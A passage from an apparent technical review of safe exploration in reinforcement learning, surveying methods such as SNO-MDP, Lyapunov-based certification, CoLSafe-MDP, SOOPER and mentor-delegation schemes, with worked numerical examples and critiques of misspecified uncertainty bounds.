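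To decide when to stop expanding the certified area, the agent plans in an imaginary MDP that contains the whole optimistic set. It assigns each certified state its lowest plausible reward and each uncertified state its highest. If the best policy in this MDP never leaves the certified area, further expansion can't increase the agent's reward. For example, a rover that has certified a site with a reward of at least 7 per step can stop if no unresolved site could give more than 6. If one could give 10, the rover may have to continue.

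Wachi and Sui tested SNO-MDP on a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain with a slope limit of 25 degrees. They counted the reward each agent collected over the whole run, as a share of what an agent with full knowledge collected:

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of safety and reward | 1.00 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, early stop weighted by the chance that states are safe | 0.81 | 0 |
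| SNO-MDP, early stop as described | 0.78 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stop | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

Without the early stop, the agent spent much of the run certifying the safety of areas it didn't need. The weighted version did slightly better, but the proof that the final policy is nearly optimal no longer applies to it. SafeMDP scored low, as expected, because it is not designed to maximize rewards.

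### Certifying a controller by its region of attraction

A tilted pendulum is safe only if its controller can bring it upright again. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines safety by a policy's region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to its target without leaving the set.

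Control engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, then those states form a region of attraction. The energy of a physical system is often a good choice for v.

The agent doesn't know exactly how the system moves, but its model gives confidence bounds on the next state, and from them it can calculate the highest plausible value of v after the next step, u(x, π(x)). The test is

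u(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ τ.

The program checks this on a grid where every state is within τ of a grid point. The last term covers the states between grid points, using L_Δ, a limit on how fast the change in v can vary between states.

In a simple example without the grid correction, a cart should stay at position 0 and v(x) = x². At x = 1, the model predicts that the controller will bring the cart to 0.8, give or take 0.1. The worst case is 0.9, so v falls from 1 to at most 0.81 and the state passes. At x = 2, the prediction is 1.9, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 2.2, where v rises from 4 to 4.84, so the state fails even though the controller would probably bring the cart closer to 0.

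An exploratory action doesn't have to lower v, as long as it leaves the system in the region, where the current policy can take over as a safe fallback. If the region extends from −1.5 to 1.5, the agent at x = 1 may try a push that could carry the cart as far as 1.4, but not one that could carry it to 1.6. Each trial narrows the bounds, so more states pass the test and the region can grow. The agent can also change its policy to enlarge the region, and return to the old policy if the new policy's region turns out to be smaller.

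Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the neural-network policy controlled the pendulum much better and had a larger certified region. The pendulum never fell during those measurements. As in the SafeMDP experiment, the confidence intervals were narrower than the theory requires.

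The method needs a first policy that works near the target and a suitable Lyapunov function, and the grid limits it to small systems. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 points, and a robot with six variables needs a trillion. The agent can keep using the last certified policy while the check runs, so the check doesn't have to run in real time.

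### Practising on an analogous action

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and the pendulum method all treat the result of an action as fixed. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, handle random results whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. They compare their agent to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. The practice helps because a step on one rope works like a step on the other, even if the ropes are far apart.

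An analogy links an untried state-action pair (s, a) with a pair (s̃, ã) that the agent can practise safely. It comes with a function α that matches their outcomes, so that falling off the high rope corresponds to falling off the low one, and with a limit Δ on how much the probabilities can differ:

Σ_{s′} | P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã) | ≤ Δ.

The designers supply α and Δ, and they mark immediately dangerous state-action pairs with negative rewards. The agent has to find out which other actions lead to danger later, the way losing balance leads to a fall.

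To rule out a disaster completely, the agent also needs to know a number τ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ. Suppose τ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.025. If the agent takes 113 steps on the low rope without falling, it can be 99% confident that the chance of a fall there is at most 0.04 per step. The chance on the high rope is then at most 0.065, which is below τ, so it must be zero. With τ = 0.001 and Δ reduced in proportion, the same argument requires about 11,500 steps without a fall.

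The agent adds an action to its safe set only if every possible outcome leaves it with a safe way back. This excludes any action with even a small chance of disaster, however useful. Because the rule is this strict, the guarantee holds for runs of any length. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, and it falls clearly short of the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. Allowing a small risk at every step would not give this guarantee, because the risk would add up over a long run.

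Roderick and colleagues tested the algorithm, called ASE, in a gridworld of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and in a simple platform game. They gave all the methods the same analogies and ran each one five times. These are the average numbers of unsafe states the agents entered:

| Method | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, an explorer that heads for promising states | 85 | 83 |
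| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |

Before settling on a good policy, ASE also took far fewer poor actions than safe versions of R-max and epsilon-greedy. In the platform game, it practised only on the side of the first island that was relevant to reaching the goal.

These results depend mostly on the analogies. In the game, two actions counted as analogous if they were the same move on the same surface (sand, ice or concrete) and the states differed only in horizontal position. This definition required knowing that the surface matters and horizontal position doesn't. The proof also assumes that the safe area always contains a good enough analogy for every step on the way back from a new action. Without one, the agent may never expand its safe set far enough to find the best safe policy.

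### A cheaper estimate on Mars

The computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, otherwise keeps the main elements of SNO-MDP: the distance rule, the checks for reaching and returning, the pessimistic and optimistic sets, and separate phases for safety and reward.

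In the experiments, the estimate for a cell is the plain average of all measurements taken in that cell and its four direct neighbours. The program stores a few running totals for each cell. A new measurement changes the totals of at most five cells, so updating the estimates takes the same time after ten thousand measurements as after ten.

The confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

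Lλ + a noise term,

where λ is the radius of the average, here one cell. The noise term shrinks as measurements accumulate. The term Lλ stays, because a neighbour's true value can differ from the cell's own by that much, and no amount of data from the neighbour will remove the difference. With L = 0.08 and the paper's other settings on a 1,600-cell grid, the interval is the estimate ± 0.35 after one measurement, ± 0.15 after ten and ± 0.10 after a hundred, and it never gets narrower than ± 0.08.

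Exploration ends when the widest confidence interval in the certified area is no wider than 2β̄. The designers must choose a β̄ greater than Lλ, because a smaller target could keep the agent measuring forever. The guarantee on reward allows the final policy to fall short of the best safe one by up to 2β̄/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a top reward of 1 per step, this shortfall can be more than 16 out of a possible 100.

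On the Mars map, Murali and colleagues define the safety value as minus the tangent of the slope and set the threshold at a slope of 29 degrees. One measurement on flat ground gives a lower bound about 0.20 above the threshold, enough to certify cells up to 2.5 away. On a steady 20-degree slope, the agent needs nearly 50 measurements before it can certify the next cell. On a steady slope steeper than about 21.5 degrees, it typically can't certify the next cell at all, although slopes up to 29 degrees count as safe.

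The researchers compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid, about a sixth of which was unsafe:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for safety exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The saving in computation is the most convincing result, because it follows from how the estimator works and also appeared on a synthetic grid. Exploration was almost 14 times as fast, and the two phases together were 2.4 times as fast.

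The difference in reward is harder to interpret. Murali and colleagues attribute it to CoLSafe-MDP certifying nearly three times as many states, but they report 1,979 certified states on a grid with only 1,600 cells, so at least one of the counts behind that comparison must be wrong. On the synthetic grid, the two methods reached similar rewards and neither broke the safety limit.

The single violation is also weak evidence against SNO-MDP. Wachi and Sui recorded no violations on their own Mars map, and Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's settings to reproduce its published results.

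CoLSafe-MDP certifies states in less computing time but needs more measurements to do it, as its designers acknowledge. Extra measurements take almost no time in a simulation, but a real rover has to drive to each one. If driving to the next cell takes a minute, the first extra trip takes longer than the 51 seconds of computing time that the method saved on this map.

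## What happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Every certificate in the previous section depends on numbers the designers supply, such as the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how irregular the unknown function is, and the noise level. If any of them is wrong, safety may not hold with the stated high probability.

In the earlier grid, a lower bound of 0.20 and L = 0.08 per cell let the agent certify cells up to 2.5 cells away. If the designers halve L to 0.04, the distance doubles to 5, and the agent certifies 80 new cells instead of 20. Suppose the true value at the measured cell is 0.22 and safety actually falls by 0.08 per cell towards the east. Three cells east, the value is 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02, which is below the threshold of 0, but the agent has certified that cell and the two beyond it. The confidence interval at the measured cell was correct, so measuring there again would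 not reveal the mistake.

Doubling L to 0.16 is safe but leaves only the four direct neighbours. Two measurements that differ by more than L allows show that L is too low, but no set of measurements can show that it is high enough, because the steepest slope may be somewhere the agent hasn't been.

### The widths that theory requires and the widths people use

With a Gaussian process, the critical number is usually B, an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The kernel is the Gaussian process's rule for how closely the values at two points are related. Roughly speaking, a function has a large norm if it is tall or varies faster than the kernel would suggest. If the interval extends w standard deviations on each side of the estimate, a standard theorem requires

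w = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)),

where R is the noise level, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of measured points, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a function with norm 10, w is therefore always above 10.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that implementations of SafeOpt and its variants set the width w to a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes the same criticism of most later algorithms. A fixed width can work well in practice, but the safety theorem no longer applies.

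To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. Reward is the share of the gap between the safety threshold and the function's maximum that the agent had closed by the end. The last row shows results for their own algorithm, LoSBO, which doesn't use B for safety.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Reward |
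|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The theorem's guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, with an allowed failure probability of 1%. With B = 2.5 the average violation rate was below 1%, but an average can be that low even when the rate for some functions is higher. Someone tuning a single machine has only one function and can't know in advance whether it is one of those.

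The correct norm removed the violations, but it made the intervals so wide that nearly a third of the runs never started exploring. A better proof may not narrow them. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows that for at least one kernel, intervals of this form can't be substantially narrower than those the theory gives once there is enough data. Narrower intervals for that kernel require assuming more about the function, though other kernels may allow them without further assumptions.

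Correct values of B and R don't guarantee safety either. SafeOpt also violated the safety limit when Fiedler and colleagues gave it the true norm but a kernel that assumed the function varied four times more slowly than it did. A review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), warns that safety depends heavily on such settings and that it is often unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

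### Relying on a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to work out B from what engineers know. An engineer may know how sensitive a machine is to a change in one of its settings, which is information about L, but not the norm of the machine's performance function.

LoSBO therefore leaves the norm out of the safety test. The agent may try an option x if an earlier trial of some option x′ gave a measurement y with

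y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. This is SafeOpt's distance rule with y − E as the lower bound, so x is certain to be safe if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process still decides which safe option to try next. If its model is wrong, the agent may waste trials, but it won't try anything unsafe.

LoSBO did best in the table, but it used information that a real user wouldn't have. The researchers calculated the steepest slope of each test function and set L 10% above it. A real user couldn't simply measure slopes on the machine first, because those measurements would have to be safe too. LoSBO also needs a hard limit on the noise, which Gaussian noise doesn't have, and there is no proof that it explores enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen.

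CoLSafe-MDP, Murali and colleagues' Mars method, also needs L and a noise level but no norm. Estimating L from a few measurements can make an agent too cautious. In *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), which optimises strings of zeros and ones, early estimates of L were too high and slowed progress. In one setting, an overestimate kept the safe region from ever reaching the real safety limit.

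### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the norm of the simplest function that fits the measurements. This is never higher than the true norm and usually lower, and underestimating the norm is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead generate 1,000 random functions that all fit the measurements so far and sort them by norm. They discard some of the functions with the largest norms, up to nearly 80 with their settings, and use the largest remaining norm as B. They prove that, with 99% confidence, this B is at least as large as the true norm with a probability of 90%. As measurements accumulate, they constrain the random functions more, and B falls.

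In a test on 200 functions, B was too low for two of them, or 1%, within the 10% allowed. On another function, with norm 5, SafeOpt didn't find the best option in the time available when the norm was guessed to be 25, and it made unsafe trials when the guess was 1. The new algorithm found the best option safely on the same function. It also tuned a controller for a real inverted pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

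Part of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around each trial, an idea from *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024). A function is often most irregular where it is unsafe. For example, a controller setting just past the point of instability can make performance collapse. An agent that stays in the safe region doesn't need a B large enough to cover that collapse.

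The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true function's distribution and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. If the true function has a kind of sudden drop that the random functions rarely have, B can be too low even if all 1,000 random functions fit the data. The 200 test functions were random combinations of the same kernel, so the test provides little evidence about this case.

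*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use the norm. The method also generates random functions that fit the data, but uses their highest and lowest values at each option directly as the confidence bounds. Because the designers choose what the random functions look like, the functions can include sudden jumps, which most smoothness assumptions rule out. In an example with 1,000 options, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions. A version that counts how many of them shape the bounds required 1,877 in total.

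This method assumes that the true function comes from the distribution that the designers sample from, and the researchers leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work. In an experiment on a real pendulum, all 20 trials were safe, but the method guaranteed nothing about the run as a whole. The guarantee applies to each trial separately and allowed a 10% chance of failure in each, which can add up to 100% after ten trials.

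Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm without using random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, compute the norm of the simplest fit each time, and extrapolate to the value at which the norm levels off. In one-dimensional tests with known norms, the estimated upper bound was within about half a percent of the true norm. In one case it was slightly too low, 4.49873 instead of 4.49880, although the paper describes it as always an upper bound.

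The method requires noise-free measurements on a dense grid, up to 513 points for a function of one variable, and every measurement must be safe to take. These requirements suit its intended use, replacing a slow but known controller with a fast approximation, but not exploration, where the agent needs a certificate because it doesn't yet know which measurements are safe.

### When neural networks agree and are wrong

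Agents that learn from images usually have no Gaussian process. A common substitute is an ensemble of neural networks, like the one in Leave No Trace. If f₁(x), …, f_N(x) are the networks' predictions and f̄(x) is the average, the disagreement is

σ²(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))².

Where there is plenty of data, the networks in an ensemble agree because they all fit it. Elsewhere they can differ, and designers treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *UNIQ* (2026) calls this disagreement a reliable signal in regions the networks weren't trained on, but notes that its scale depends on the task. A disagreement of 0.1 may be unusually high for one robot and normal for another.

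The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, because they share the same data and usually the same design. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that their disagreement comes only from randomness in training. The disagreement therefore doesn't measure how much the predictions would have changed if the agent had collected different data. In that paper's experiments, though, training randomness was the larger of the two sources of uncertainty.

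*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement predicts error in networks that forecast the results of actions. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and so resembled the training data, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. The forecasts also drifted towards situations from the training data, even when the real environment did not. Disagreement thus failed as a warning in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent needs one. The measurements cover one family of five networks, so other designs may do better.

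Disagreement can also be high because the environment is random, even where the robot has explored it well. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) observes that the simple variance mixes this randomness with lack of knowledge, and uses a measure that separates the two. With the simple variance, a robot may treat a windy ledge as unfamiliar even after exploring it thoroughly, and more data won't change that.

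Recalibration can correct the scale of an uncertainty estimate. In a small example in *JUCAL* (2026), the networks disagreed more outside the training data, but not by enough, and their estimate of the noise was slightly too high. JUCAL corrects this by multiplying disagreement and noise by separate factors. *CLEAR* (2025) explains why a single factor isn't enough. Suppose the noise is 0.3 everywhere, and disagreement is 0.02 near the data and 0.1 far away, where the true error from lack of knowledge is 0.5. Multiplying only disagreement by 5 gives total uncertainty of 0.4 near the data and 0.8 far away. A single factor would have to double both noise and disagreement to reach 0.8 far away, which would raise the total near the data to 0.64 instead of 0.4.

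But multiplying every disagreement by the same number doesn't change which situations look riskiest, so the correlation stays at 0.027. If the networks agree completely on a wrong answer, the scaled disagreement is still zero. The designers also need known errors to choose the factor, and before exploration they have none from places the agent hasn't visited. A separate score for how closely a situation resembles the training data can change the order, and adding one improved the ranking of errors in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*.

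### Where a growing safe zone stops

Even if all the assumptions hold, an agent can learn only from places it may safely visit. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far this lets it get. Their environment has no randomness, but the agent's model lists several possible next states for each state and action, and the true one must be among them. The feasible zone contains the state-action pairs for which every listed outcome is safe and leaves the agent with another action in the zone. Their algorithm, SEE, alternates between two steps:

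1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try everything in that zone, record the true outcomes, and use the Lipschitz limit to remove impossible outcomes from the lists outside it.

As the model improves, the zone grows, and exploring the larger zone provides data that improves the model further. Suppose an action in the zone turns out to lead to position 4 on a whole-number grid. According to the initial model, a similar action just outside the zone, at distance 1, could lead to any position from 2 to 6. With L = 1.73, its outcome must be within 1.73 of position 4, so it can only be 3, 4 or 5. If 6 was the only unsafe possibility, the zone can now include this action.

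The process halts when the zone can't grow under the current model and data from the zone can't rule out any more outcomes. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration, and SEE reaches it after finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions. Some safe actions may still be outside the zone, and only a stronger assumption about the environment can add them. Yang and colleagues also prove that once a zone is as large as its model permits, it can grow only if the model improves outside it, so safe exploration always needs some way to generalise from inside the zone to outside.

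In three simulated tasks, SEE never broke a safety limit. It found all of the true feasible zone for an object moving along a line, 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may not be the true equilibrium, because removing every impossible outcome is too hard to compute exactly and the program uses a quicker test that misses some of them.

The moving object shows how sensitive the halting point is to L, whose true value was 1.73:

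| Assumed L | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. The sudden drop probably comes from the whole-number grid. In the example above, L = 2 would leave position 6 on the list and the action outside the zone. Initial knowledge mattered as much. SEE found the whole zone when the model was exact in a small region around the object's resting state, but only 0.04% of the zone when the model was exact at the resting state alone.

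Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high L and lowering it until the zone is a reasonable size, without going below the true value. They also describe a way to estimate that value from the steepest changes in recorded data, but the recordings may not include the steepest change that can occur. The zone also grows if the designers lower L too far, and they may not find out until the agent reaches an unsafe state.

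## When to stop exploring, fall back or ask for help

An uncertainty estimate protects an agent only if a high value changes what the agent does. A rover that can't confirm the slope ahead is safe could stop exploring for good and work with the map it has, switch temporarily to a safe fallback policy such as driving back along its own tracks, or radio an operator. An uncertainty threshold can govern any of these decisions, but the harm from setting it badly differs. An agent that stops exploring too early permanently performs worse than it could have. One that falls back too readily loses reward until it has learned more, and one that asks for help too readily takes up people's time.

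### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

All three decisions require an agent that can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this ability into a formal requirement, KWIK for short. A learner receives inputs one at a time. For each one it must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know", and in the second case it gets to observe the output, possibly with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

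- A single prediction that is off by more than ε fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- The number of "I don't know" answers in a run must stay below a fixed bound, which should grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

Both conditions must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs. This requirement suits an exploring agent because its own actions determine its next inputs, which may not resemble past ones.

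In one example, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge has three known features. The cost of crossing an edge is a weighted sum of its features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. All three paths include four edges with features (1, 1, 1). The middle path adds one edge with features (1, 0, 0), the bottom path adds two edges with features (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the top path adds two edges that both have features (0, 0, 1).

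After one trip along the middle path, the agent knows that a (1, 1, 1) edge costs 3, a (1, 0, 0) edge costs 1, and the whole path costs 13. By subtraction, a (0, 1, 1) edge costs 2. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can reject it without trying it. The agent can't work out the cost of a (0, 0, 1) edge from what it has seen, so it doesn't know the cost of the top path.

An agent that fits weights to its data might choose (1, 1, 1), which matches every observation so far. It would then predict a cost of 14 for the top path and take the middle one forever. A KWIK agent tries the top path, discovers that the extra edges add no cost, and reduces its cost by 1 on every later trip. With three features, it can take a suboptimal path at most three times.

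R-max's division of state-action pairs into known and unknown is a KWIK learner too. To estimate one transition probability to within ε, it needs at most

(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

observations, which is 738 for ε = δ = 0.05. The bound for a whole MDP grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

Refusing to guess can make learning much slower. Suppose an output is "yes" only if certain conditions, out of a list of n, all hold, and the learner has to find out which ones matter. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know" answers. If every mistake is a crash, the agent can't guess, even though guessing would be faster.

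KWIK doesn't specify what an agent should do once it recognizes that it doesn't know something. R-max tries the unknown action, which a safe agent often mustn't do. Li and colleagues also assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, and they list the case where they don't as an open problem.

### Ending exploration for good

It makes sense to stop exploring once the remaining uncertainty can't change the best policy by more than a set amount. Let V_low be the lowest plausible value of the best policy the agent has certified. Let V_high be the highest plausible value of any policy that could still turn out to be safe. The agent stops when

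V_high − V_low ≤ ε,

where ε is now the loss of reward that the designers are willing to accept. If the confidence bounds hold, the final gap is at most ε.

Suppose edge costs in the three-path example can't be negative. After its first trip, the agent knows that the top path costs at least 12, so switching to it could save at most 1 per trip. With ε = 0.5 the agent tries it, and with ε = 1 it stops. The possibility that the top path costs 100 doesn't affect the decision, because in that case the agent would keep using the middle path. SNO-MDP's early stop works on the same principle, whereas CoLSafe-MDP stops when its confidence intervals are narrow enough, whether or not they affect the choice of policy.

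The right ε depends on how long the agent will be in use. A trial that could save 1 per trip may be worth a large loss if the agent has 1,000 trips left, but not if it has ten.

The inequality may also never hold, for example if a promising site lies beyond an unsafe strip. The agent then needs a second rule, which is to stop when no permitted action can narrow the bounds that matter, as happens at Yang and colleagues' equilibrium. A gap may remain, but the agent can report where it is and how large it might be, so a person can decide whether the site is worth inspecting.

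Permanently stopping exploration assumes that the environment won't change. After a landslide, a rover that has stopped exploring still has its old safety certificates, which may no longer be valid, and it collects new data only on the routes it happens to use.

### Falling back when the budget runs short

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets an agent explore as long as it can still fall back on a cautious policy without exceeding a cost budget, d. The cautious policy comes from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, an exploring policy proposes an action, and the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the cautious policy.

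In symbols, the agent goes ahead at step t if

C_t + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) < d,

where C_t is the discounted cost so far and

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵏ ( c(s_k, a_k) + λ‖σ(s_k, a_k)‖ ) ].

The expectation is over simulated runs in the agent's learned model that start with action a in state s and then follow the fallback. The ordinary cost is c, σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next state, and λ is the weight on that uncertainty. The penalty makes up for possible errors in the model, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's penalty did for the probability of return.

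For example, an agent might have a budget of d = 10 and a cost so far of 6. If the predicted future cost of an action, discounted to the start of the episode, is 3, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. If the prediction is 5, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over. That 5 might consist of 2 in ordinary cost and 3 in uncertainty penalty. If more data later reduces the penalty to 1, the total for the same action falls to 9 and the agent can take it.

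The check works because the agent runs it before acting. The agent takes an action only if it can still fall back within the budget afterwards, so if the next proposed action fails the check, it can fall back without exceeding the budget.

This argument concerns expected cost. A predicted cost of 3 could mean a 10% chance of a cost of 30, in which case one episode in ten would end with a total cost of 36, despite the budget of 10. Discounting also makes late damage look small. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only about 0.7 to the discounted total.

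### How SOOPER learns to need its fallback less

The exploring policy trains in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the fallback would take over in reality, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. If a shortcut triggers a fallback worth 30 and a wider route earns 50 without triggering it, the policy learns to take the wider route. Ending the run this way already accounts for the budget, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the policy without handling a constraint.

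The policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The resulting data helps it find better rewards and reduces the uncertainty penalty, so that more actions pass the check. Because SOOPER expands the safe area and pursues rewards at the same time, unlike SNO-MDP, Wendl and colleagues can bound the reward lost over all N episodes of learning. With high probability, the total regret is at most of order

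Γ^(7/2) · √N,

and every policy the agent uses keeps its expected cost within d. Γ is the most that about N log N measurements can reveal about the environment's dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. The bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), since otherwise the total grows at least as fast as the number of episodes. Γ grows that slowly for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones.

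The proof requires known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, and a calibrated model, all of which the previous section showed to be hard to obtain. The fallback must also meet the budget in every environment that the agent initially considers plausible, and its cost from *every* state must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. A policy that is safe from the starting line but not from halfway round a bend doesn't qualify.

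The theorem's value for λ can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, intervals extending two standard deviations on each side, and costs of at most 1, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost, more than half of a budget of 10. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimated σ from the disagreement in an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to their results.

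### SOOPER on benchmarks and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained a cautious policy for each of five simulated tasks under altered dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the true dynamics. They compared it with three other methods that started from the same policies. SOOPER kept average cost within the budget throughout learning in all five tasks. In each task, its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within budget.

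Two of the methods compared with SOOPER, CRPO and Primal-Dual, aren't designed to be safe during learning, so it's unsurprising that SOOPER is safer. SAILR is a fairer comparison because it also switches to a backup policy when an action looks too risky.

SOOPER also stayed within budget in two harder settings. In one, it learned to swing up a pole on a cart from small greyscale images and came close to the best possible reward. In the other, its starting policy came only from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, and it got more reward than the other methods.

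The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received a new action 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. The starting policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept the average measured cost within the budget throughout learning, although a single run could have exceeded it. This is good evidence that the method can work outside simulation, but five runs of one car on one task can't show how often it would fail.

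SOOPER assumes that someone resets the agent to a new starting state after each episode. The budget resets too. If the budget allows an expected 0.01 crashes per episode, the agent may crash ten times in 1,000 episodes without breaking the constraint. This is acceptable for a model car that someone can put back on the track, but not for a rover on Mars. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work both learning in a single run without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states.

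### Learning from a mentor which actions are safe

If an agent can't be reset and lacks a safe fallback for some situations, it can ask a mentor for help. The mentor can show it which actions are safe, so it doesn't have to try dangerous ones to find out.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an agent an advisor who can act in its place. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

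From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it is, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which can't lead into a trap because the advisor never takes actions that do. If not, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what happens. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

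The agent can learn to perform much better than its advisor. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that acts completely at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally.

An agent with discount factor γ in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves a bound on regret that grows as the ¾ power of this horizon, and a bound on the number of delegations that grows as only the ¼ power. For a horizon of a million steps, the bounds are about 32,000 for regret and 32 for delegations, ignoring constant factors. But both bounds also include the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a list of 100 hypotheses multiplies them by 1,000.

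### Avoiding anything without precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids the strong assumption that the agent's list of hypotheses is finite. The list can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The paper assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

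The agent keeps the most probable environments until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples a possible environment and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would earn there. It lets the mentor act for that step if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

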